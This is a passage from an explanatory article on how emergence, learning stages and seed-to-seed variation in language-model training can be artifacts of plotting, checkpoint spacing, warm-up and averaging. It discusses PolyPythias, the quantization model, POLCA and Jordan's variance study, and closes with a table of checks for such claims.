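Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think the work of Schaeffer and colleagues does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One reason to keep scoring answers as right or wrong is that people often need the whole answer to be correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the share of usable ten-token answers rises from about a third to nine-tenths, even if the learning was gradual.

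Schaeffer and colleagues also mention the worry that models might acquire dangerous capabilities without warning. A smoother score could provide warning, but only if someone already tracks it and knows the value at which the capability becomes usable.

### The time axis

Suppose a score rises by one point every 1,000 steps and reaches 100 at step 100,000. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, 90 of those points come in the last fifth of the plot, so steady progress looks like a late jump. A score that starts at 0 and gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in steps is a straight line on that axis. On a linear axis, it reaches 60 in the first 1% of training and then seems to level off.

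Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis makes later transitions look sharper. A transition from step 1,000 to 11,000 looks about 25 times as wide as one from step 100,000 to 110,000, though both last 10,000 steps.

Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look abrupt and hide differences in timing between runs. To save computing, van der Wal and colleagues measured the accuracy of the PolyPythias models at doubling intervals up to step 512, at step 1,000, and then at steps 3,000, 13,000, 23,000 and so on. A run that improved steadily from step 3,000 to step 13,000 could have the same accuracy at both checkpoints as one that jumped at step 8,000. Ten runs that jumped at ten different steps between those checkpoints would seem to have jumped together. The paper describes the period from step 1,000 to step 10,000 as a separate stage of learning, but only one of the tested checkpoints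 lies between those two steps.

The learning rate can also produce an apparent stage. It usually rises from near zero to its maximum during a warm-up, then falls for the rest of training. To measure how fast the models' internal vectors changed, Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify features such as parts of speech from the vectors. They then calculated the angle between probes from successive checkpoints. The angle peaked at about step 2,000, when the warm-up ends, and they note that it roughly follows the learning rate. The peak may therefore show only that the weight updates were largest then. The early checkpoints also get further apart, which would increase the angle even if the vectors changed at a constant speed.

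Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the learning-rate warm-up may have affected their four stages of divergence between seeds. They suggest that predictions hardly change before step 16 because the learning rate is so small. If the rate rises linearly until step 2,000, the first 16 steps together amount to less than a tenth of one step at the full rate. The apparent first stage may therefore be mostly an effect of the warm-up.

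Induction heads also form in Pythia at about the time the warm-up ends, so the Pythia runs alone can't separate the effects of the two.

### Averages over runs and tokens

Suppose ten runs each jump from 0% to 100%, one at step 10,000, another at step 20,000, and so on up to step 100,000. Their mean rises by 10 points every 10,000 steps. At step 50,000 it is 50%, a score that no run has. The median goes from 0% to 100% between steps 40,000 and 60,000, when most of the runs don't change.

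PolyPythias plots the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the runs. Two unusual runs out of ten can lie entirely outside this range. Van der Wal and colleagues found the outlier seeds 3 and 4 because they also compared the scores of individual runs.

An average over tokens can hide jumps within a single run. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjecture that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Under this hypothesis, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the k-th quantum follows a power law:

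pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the network uses it, the remaining reducible loss after n quanta is proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.4, a network must learn 5.7 times as many quanta to halve this remaining loss. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often the data require it, the tenth takes 25 times as long as the first, and the hundredth 631 times as long. The total loss then falls along a smooth curve made up of ever smaller and rarer drops.

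Michaud and colleagues tested this with 500 sparse parity tasks, each with its own three relevant positions out of 100. They made some tasks much more common than others, following the same power law. On each task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly. The results were noisier when they varied network size instead of the amount of data. They suggest the starting weights may influence which quanta a network learns.

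The evidence from language models is weaker. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They explain the gradual improvement by assuming that most predictions need several quanta. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because both sudden and gradual improvement on a token would fit it.

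*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how loss depends on network size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. It also argues that learning time should be inversely proportional to frequency only under plain gradient descent, whereas Michaud and colleagues used Adam. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) changes the rule for the order of learning so that the order depends on both how often the data require a new computation and how complex that computation is, given what the network has already learned.

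Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence for jumps on single tokens in models with up to 6 billion weights. They shifted the tokens' loss curves in time so that the main drops coincided, and the drops had nearly the same shape whether they came early or late. The average shape of the drops, together with their distribution over time, was enough to reproduce how fast the total loss fell. But they used a single S-curve as a simple summary of each token's loss, which would not show whether the token had improved in several steps.

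### Breakthroughs that cancel out

Even the loss on a single token can hide several changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses a method called POLCA to separate them.

The method first builds a set of directions in the space of all weights. At regular intervals during training, it adds the direction in which the loss curves most strongly, leaving out anything that earlier directions already cover. It discards directions along which the average loss does not fall over the run.

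Then they estimate how much the movement along each direction b changed the loss on each token x:

change ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩ + curvature correction

Here ⟨b, v⟩ is the component of v along b, so the main term is the slope of the token's loss along b times the distance the weights moved along b. If the slope is −2 along one direction and 1.5 along another, and the weights move 0.1 along both, the loss changes by −0.20 along the first and 0.15 along the second. The token's ordinary loss therefore falls by only 0.05.

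Finally, they add up these changes over training to get one curve per token for each direction, then group tokens with similarly shaped curves. A group has a hidden breakthrough if its curves bend most sharply, on average, after the ordinary loss levels off.

One test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss separated the digit positions (units, tens and so on) fairly well but did not separate sums that involve carrying from those that don't. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry, which is about what chance would produce, since two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time. In the purest POLCA group, 97% of the tokens involved a carry. After step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups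 based on ordinary loss.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The 97% is the highest value in any group, and POLCA has more chances to produce a nearly pure group because it forms new groups for every direction. The test for hidden breakthroughs also relies on the break formula of Chen and colleagues, which returns a step for any curve, even one without a break. A group whose curves contained only noise would pass the test, because its steps would be scattered over the run and their average would fall near the middle. The better evidence is that POLCA recovered carrying, a skill the researchers could check independently.

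In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers kept 26 directions, and for 22 of them at least one group had a simple grammatical description. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition model every 20 steps, which they say may require too many resources for larger models. The directions are also specific to the weights of one run, so comparing seeds would require matching the groups by the tokens in them.

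### How random abilities can give stable scores

Most PolyPythias runs of the same size end with similar benchmark scores, yet individual abilities, such as copying a particular string, appear at very different times in different runs or not at all. A benchmark that draws on many abilities can hide this variation by averaging over them. Suppose each of 1,000 questions needs its own ability, and each run acquires each ability independently with a 50% chance. The runs' scores would then average 50%, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, although any two runs would differ on about half the questions.

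If the 1,000 questions depended on only ten abilities, 100 questions each, the standard deviation would be 16 points. Stable scores therefore suggest that no small set of randomly acquired abilities determines the result, though any one ability could still vary from run to run.

Real runs agree more than those in this example because some questions are easy for all of them. PolyPythias runs have a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 would mean independent answers and 1 would mean identical ones.

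### Real differences and test-set noise

Two equally good networks rarely get the same test score, because they make different mistakes and a test contains only some of the possible questions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Keller Jordan measured how much of the spread in scores between runs comes from this effect. For each of several training lengths, he trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After 64 epochs, the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images.

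Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so most of their advantage came from the particular images in the half used to rank them.

If every network made its mistakes independently from image to image, the variance of the test error would be

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. Any variance beyond this is an estimate of how much the networks differ in their accuracy on all possible images of the same kind:

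| Length of training | Observed standard deviation | Expected from independent mistakes | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 0.145 | 0.033 |

Most of the spread is therefore real after short training, but almost none of it is after long training. The short runs were complete runs, with the learning rate falling to zero, so they aren't quite the same as early checkpoints of the long ones. But they suggest that networks can differ in quality while they are still learning and then reach nearly the same accuracy. How close a run is to convergence seems to matter more than its length. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), training took at most 20 epochs, yet the real variance was at least five times smaller than the variance on the test set.

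Jordan found two exceptions. When he fine-tuned the large version of BERT 1,000 times, the standard deviation between runs was 2.24 points in test scores and an estimated 2.08 points in true performance. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also varied more in true performance on sketches, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs. Jordan does not know why unfamiliar data have this effect, but it is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' finding that HANS scores varied widely among copies of BERT with similar scores on the ordinary test.

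For large language models, the ten smaller models that Madaan and colleagues trained are some of the best evidence. Each has 7 billion weights, and only the starting weights differ, since all ten runs used the same data in the same order. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds | 95% interval for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
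| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | ±8.30 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | ±3.98 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | ±2.74 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | ±0.93 |

The interval shows how far one model's score might move if the benchmark had different questions of the same kind. The standard deviation between seeds, averaged here over all 21 checkpoints, shows how much another run's score would differ on the same questions. It is smaller than the interval partly because every run is tested on the same easy and hard questions. Deciding whether a new training method is better than the old one on a fixed benchmark requires the standard deviation between seeds, and claiming that a model has an ability in general also requires the interval.

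Madaan and colleagues recommend continuous scores because these had a higher ratio of average score to standard deviation than accuracy did on every benchmark they compared. This ratio overstates the advantage, because a model that guesses at random also has a stable average. Subtracting the chance level from the average before dividing gives ARC-Challenge a ratio of about 26 with the continuous score and 17 with accuracy. For HellaSwag, accuracy has the slightly higher ratio, about 376 against 333, so continuous scores are not always more sensitive.

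Reasoning models add another source of noise. They usually sample their tokens at random from the predicted probabilities, so one finished model can give different answers each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Two of the benchmarks, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. The seeds affect only how a model generates answers, not how it was trained. Someone who tests two training runs once each therefore can't tell whether a gap as large as these standard deviations comes from training.

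### How many runs a claim needs

A larger test set doesn't make up for too few runs. If a training procedure produces an outcome in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance that it won't appear in three runs and a 35% chance that it won't appear in ten. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once, or 59 if it occurs in one run out of twenty.

At the 95% confidence level, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 100 out of 100 with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

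### Checks for a claim about stages or seeds

Different claims need different checks:

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The model improved suddenly | The log-odds of the right answers also jump, and closely spaced checkpoints show how long the jump took |
| The stage is not an effect of the learning rate | The stage does not move when the warm-up is longer or shorter |
| Runs acquire a skill at different times | The times differ by more than the gap between checkpoints |
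| Runs learn skills in the same order | The order is similar with fixed and relative thresholds |
| Some runs are better than others | Runs that do better on half the questions also do better on the other half |
| Training passes through five stages | The same method does not find five stages in an artificial run that drifts smoothly |
| Every run acquires the skill | The number of runs is large enough to limit the possible failure rate |

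When the average over runs is smooth, researchers can check whether individual runs jump by aligning the curves at each run's steepest rise. They should locate each steepest rise using half of the test questions and draw the curves using the other half. Otherwise, even random fluctuations would line up and look like a jump.

Researchers can do many of these checks with models they already have, such as calculating log-odds, dividing the questions and plotting each run separately. Saving more checkpoints around a transition requires repeating part of the run. Changing the warm-up or measuring a failure rate requires entirely new runs, so studies of large models are more likely to lack these checks than the others.
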